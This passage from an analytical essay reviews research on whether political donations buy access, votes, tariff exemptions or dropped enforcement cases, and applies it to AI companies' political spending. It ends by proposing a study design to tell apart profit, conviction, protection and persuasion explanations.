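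About half the offices agreed to a meeting whichever email they received. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 offices told about donors (12.5 percent), compared with 3 of the 127 that were not (2.4 percent). A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Shared opinions cannot explain the gap either, because the emails differed by only a few words.

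The email did not say how much the supporters had given, or to whom, so a large personal gift would probably have a bigger effect. But eight meetings are not many, and some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was more serious about the bill. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about policy, since only nine members sponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in both groups.

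Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage when they sent public records requests to local governments in five states. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Donations should matter most when officials have discretion, as a president does in choosing dinner guests.

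We can learn little about Jensen Huang or Mark Zuckerberg from either experiment. An ordinary constituent had a 2.4 percent chance of seeing someone senior, while the head of Nvidia could probably have seen any recent president without donating anything. Access through donations is likely to matter more to smaller companies and to critics of the industry competing for the same officials' time.

### Votes in Congress

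In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if money can buy policy. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, showed that the puzzle remained. Defence companies and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, a year in which the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Forty percent of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee. If donations bought contracts at that price, companies would give more until donations were no longer such a bargain.

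"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", a 2003 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, gifts had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less helpful to the donor. The paper also tested the effect of money on House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's score, from 0 to 100, for how often each member voted the way business wanted. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved the score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. Because business gives to people who already agree with it, the paper also compared each member only with the same member in other years, and the effect of the money vanished.

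They conclude that most donors give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about it and can afford it. The 94 top executives they examined gave about 0.05 percent of their annual pay. Musk's gifts for 2026 were a similar share of his wealth, which gives some support to the idea that he gave out of conviction.

But that reassuring result depends on how campaigns were funded in 2000. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, so politicians could refuse any single company and raise the money elsewhere. Super PACs did not exist yet. By 2026, three households had supplied almost all the money that Leading the Future reported, and a legislator facing an $8 million attack cannot easily match that sum with small donations.

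Money may also influence votes more easily on subjects that few voters follow, such as sugar policy. In 1985 the House kept a sugar subsidy by 267 votes to 146. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions, which totaled only $192,000. Cryptocurrency is similarly obscure, which may help to explain Fairshake's reputation. AI is becoming less obscure, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws suggests.

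### Decisions about single companies

Researchers have found larger effects when officials decide company by company. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied exemptions from the tariffs that Trump began to impose on Chinese goods in 2018. Officials had to judge many similar requests from companies under the same rules. Companies that had given to the president's party were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely to. The researchers read this as an exchange of favours, because better information from a company's lobbyists would not explain why gifts to Democrats hurt its chances.

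Lehigh University, where one of the researchers works, reports that share prices rose by about 0.55 percent around the announcement of an exemption, or $51 million for the median company. That is a modest rise, but it is far more than most companies give to politicians. Because companies were not randomly assigned to give, those that give to Republicans might differ in other ways that helped their applications, such as the goods they import.

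The tariff study's result fits the AI cases fairly well. Officials granted Huang's export licences and dropped the hiring case against SpaceX through individual decisions, with no vote in Congress. The result also supports the idea that an administration punishes opponents as well as rewarding friends, which matters for Anthropic. But the study measured gifts to a party, whereas Anthropic's political offence was to argue publicly and support AI regulation.

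*All the president's friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 to find company executives who met senior officials. Their companies' shares did better than expected around the meetings, and the companies seemed to win more government contracts and get more favourable news about regulation afterwards. But an executive may get a meeting because a contract is already close, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang probably got meetings because decisions on chips were due. The paper therefore also looked at Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, which suddenly made connections to the Obama administration worthless. Companies with those connections then did worse in the stock market. Trump stopped publishing the visitor records in his first term, so a similar study of his presidency would have to rely mostly on press reports.

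Investors seem to have expected something similar in 2024. *The Value of Corporate Political Alignment* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared 71 companies' campaign gifts with their share prices as the betting odds on the election changed. For each percentage point added to Trump's chance of winning, shares in companies that favoured Republicans gained 0.25 percent relative to shares in companies that favoured Democrats. At that rate, a rise from an even chance to certain victory would be worth 12.5 percent, which seems far too much for favours alone to explain. Investors were probably also betting on policies, such as lower taxes, that would help industries in which most companies give to Republicans.

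The evidence on donors to Trump's 2025 inauguration is weaker because it consists mostly of lists of donors and the favours they received. Moore (2025), on the investigative news site Sludge, compiled such a list for more than 150 donors to the inauguration and the White House ballroom. According to Progressive Hub, Public Citizen found that agencies halted or dropped at least 126 of more than 500 enforcement actions in Trump's first 100 days. The beneficiaries included 21 companies that had given a total of $18 million to the inauguration.

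Whether that is damning depends on how donors' cases compare with everyone else's. Agencies dropped about a quarter of all the cases. If donors had faced 84 of them, 21 dropped cases would be average, but if they had faced only 30, 21 would be striking. The published count is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

### Gifts through charities

Companies can also please politicians by giving to charities, and the public seldom notices. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues studied large US companies and found that a company's charitable foundation gave more to charities in a congressional district when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees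 gave.

The comparison is useful because a representative's new committee seat doesn't make the local food bank more deserving. The same reasoning applies to the ballroom, where companies gave to a long-established charity, and perhaps to Larry Ellison's gifts to the Tony Blair Institute. But those gifts went to a single project or institute, so nobody can check whether they rise and fall with the official's usefulness to the donor.

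*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, showed that charities may repay their donors. After receiving a corporate grant, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same federal rules as the company, and its comments were more like the company's. An official reading both sets of comments might think that two independent groups had reached the same view.

### Payments to avoid harm

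In 1987, the legal scholar Fred McChesney developed the theory behind the protection explanation, which he called "rent extraction". Economists call profits above the normal level "rents", and most had assumed that companies pay politicians to create them, for example by keeping out competitors. McChesney pointed out that politicians can also threaten to take away money a company already earns, and accept payment for not doing so.

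Suppose a company would lose $300 million from a new tax that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of passing. Its expected loss is $60 million, so it would pay up to that amount to prevent the tax. If it pays and the politician drops the idea, an outsider sees a large gift followed by no change in policy. This could explain why studies of votes find so little effect from donations. American legislators use the term "milker bills" for proposals they introduce mainly to collect money from the companies that would suffer.

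The theory is hard to test, because a gift that stopped a threat looks the same as a gift that did nothing. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that committee chairs and party leaders raise more money than other members, as the theory predicts, but companies hoping for favours would also give to them.

Meta's payments to Trump after he had talked of jailing Zuckerberg fit McChesney's account best. His theory also suggests another way to read the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Companies will soon stop paying a politician who never carries out a threat, so punishing one company can make the others more willing to give. Other AI companies saw what happened to Anthropic, so it could have this effect even if officials didn't intend it. Nobody has shown that they did, and the contract dispute gave them another reason to act.

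### Research on AI companies

Researchers have mostly listed the ways companies try to influence AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academic research, and nine to companies' control of information. Political gifts were not among the six channels the experts named most often, but the paper came out just before the 2024 election, and the experts might answer differently now.

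Those experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. The law professor Dickinson (2026), by contrast, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that when legislators write laws for a new technology, its largest companies tend to shape them and end up protected from newcomers, so general laws on fraud and injury would usually do better. California and New York don't fit his argument well, because both states put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The large companies did help to shape those laws, but mostly by weakening them.

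Birhane and colleagues have the most detailed list of mechanisms of capture, with 27 in five groups, and they found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. That number doesn't measure how captured AI policy is, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The number also depends heavily on which articles they read. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had compiled because the articles were about capture, and 75 came from a search of Reuters coverage around AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second.

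The categories are also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion. Several mechanisms, such as "playing victim" or playing down risks, require a judgement about whether a company is sincere. A company that honestly thinks a rule is bad, and says so in public, can easily be counted. The list is useful for knowing where to look for influence, but it cannot be used to separate the persuasion explanation from the profit explanation.

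Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one part of the persuasion explanation in November. Federal agencies often have to ask for public comments before they make rules. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government proposals and requests related to AI and counted the sources each one cited. Businesses cited the fewest of any group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research.

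This counts against the idea that companies win because they bring officials the best evidence, at least in public, but it doesn't rule it out. A company can describe how its own models work without citing anyone, and its staff may explain the rest in meetings that leave no record. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal citations to them. *Hall of Mirrors* is also a reason for caution about the civil society groups, some of which may have had grants from the companies.

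Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of the evidence mattered, because many of the proposals never became rules. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies mentioned a public comment, they left the rule's binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks officials often mention comments to protect their rules in court.

### Why the effect of money is hard to measure

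Donors usually support politicians who already agree with them. Andreessen Horowitz would have backed opponents of AI regulation whether or not its money could change anyone's mind, so a match between its gifts and those politicians' votes is very weak evidence that the money influenced them. Kalla and Broockman point out that the bias can also run the other way. If donors give only to undecided or hostile legislators and win some of them over, the recipients may still vote against the donors more often than other legislators do. Donations that worked would then appear to have had no effect, or even to have backfired.

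Politicians may also respond to money a donor might spend. A legislator may help a rich donor in the hope of a first gift, or to keep the donor from funding an opponent. Comparing legislators who received money with those who did not would miss this effect, because it can influence both groups. This is a serious problem for any study of Leading the Future, whose influence is supposed to come mostly from races where it spends nothing.

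The small number of AI companies is another obstacle. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are the seven large US companies that appear most often in these cases. Anthropic gave Trump the least and was the only one the government banned. But if officials had chosen one of the seven at random, they would have had a one-in-seven chance of choosing Anthropic, so the coincidence proves little without the evidence about what officials said and wrote.

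Researchers also cannot study gifts they don't know about. *Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) got around this by using three accidental leaks of donor lists from US groups that do not disclose their funders. After the leaks, the exposed companies' market value relative to the value of their assets rose by an average of 3.7 percent compared with similar companies. Investors apparently thought secret political ties were worth having. But leaks are rare, and the groups that suffer them may not be typical.

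*The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that corporate political action committees withdrew their support from politicians when an issue attracted public attention and resumed giving once attention faded. A researcher who looked only at the months of a scandal would wrongly conclude that the companies had stopped giving for good.

Political influence is hardest to observe when it stops a policy from being proposed. If a senator decides not to write an AI bill because of Fairshake's record, researchers have no bill, vote or industry letter to study. Britain's delayed AI law is a rare visible example, because Labour had promised it in a manifesto. Interviews with former staff might reveal others.

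### A study that could separate the four explanations

Federal enforcement cases offer the best chance to test whether the money works, because they are public and dated, and officials decide them one company at a time. Researchers could study every company that had an open federal case on 5 November 2024, election day. They would need to include all industries because there are too few AI companies to study alone. Public Citizen's list of more than 500 cases would be a good start.

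For each company, researchers would then collect the dates of its political gifts, its lobbying and any threats from Trump. FEC and lobbying reports give the dates of gifts to super PACs and to the last three inaugural committees. Quarterly lobbying reports also show which agencies a company contacted each quarter, and Trump's speeches and posts show when he threatened it. The outcome would be whether the agency had dropped its case against the company by the end of 2026. Researchers should compare only cases that the same agency brought under the same law, so that an agency's decision to stop enforcing a law would not be mistaken for a favour to donors.

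| Explanation | When the company gave | Whose cases agencies dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | Soon after the election, whoever won, and more often if it had an open case | Donors' more often than non-donors' |
| **Conviction** | Before the election as well as after it, and little or nothing when the other party won | Donors' and non-donors' equally often |
| **Protection** | Soon after a threat | Threatened donors' about as often as those of companies nobody threatened; threatened non-donors' least often |
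| **Persuasion** | At times unrelated to the case | Those of companies that lobbied the agency, whether or not they gave |

Some donors may have better lawyers or weaker cases against them. To check, researchers could repeat the comparison for the two years after Biden took office in 2021. If the companies that gave to Trump in 2025 also had their cases dropped unusually often in that period, the gifts would not be the reason.

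Five hundred cases would be enough to find a large effect but not a small one. Suppose 100 belonged to donors and agencies dropped a quarter of the rest. The study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if agencies dropped 39 percent of donors' cases, but would probably miss it if they dropped 30 percent. Adding cases from Trump's first term would help.

Lobbying reports include only some of the inaugural gifts, according to NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term and Gave Big*, so researchers would have to combine them with the inaugural committee's own report. The same analysis found that many of the companies had sharply criticised Trump in the past, which would help to identify donors who were not acting from conviction. CREW, a watchdog group, has compiled donors to other projects close to Trump, including the celebrations of the country's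 250th anniversary. Researchers could also use the leaked ballroom list to compare donors who asked for anonymity with donors who let the White House publish their names. If officials were rewarding gifts, both groups should have done equally well, because the president's fundraisers knew who all of them were.
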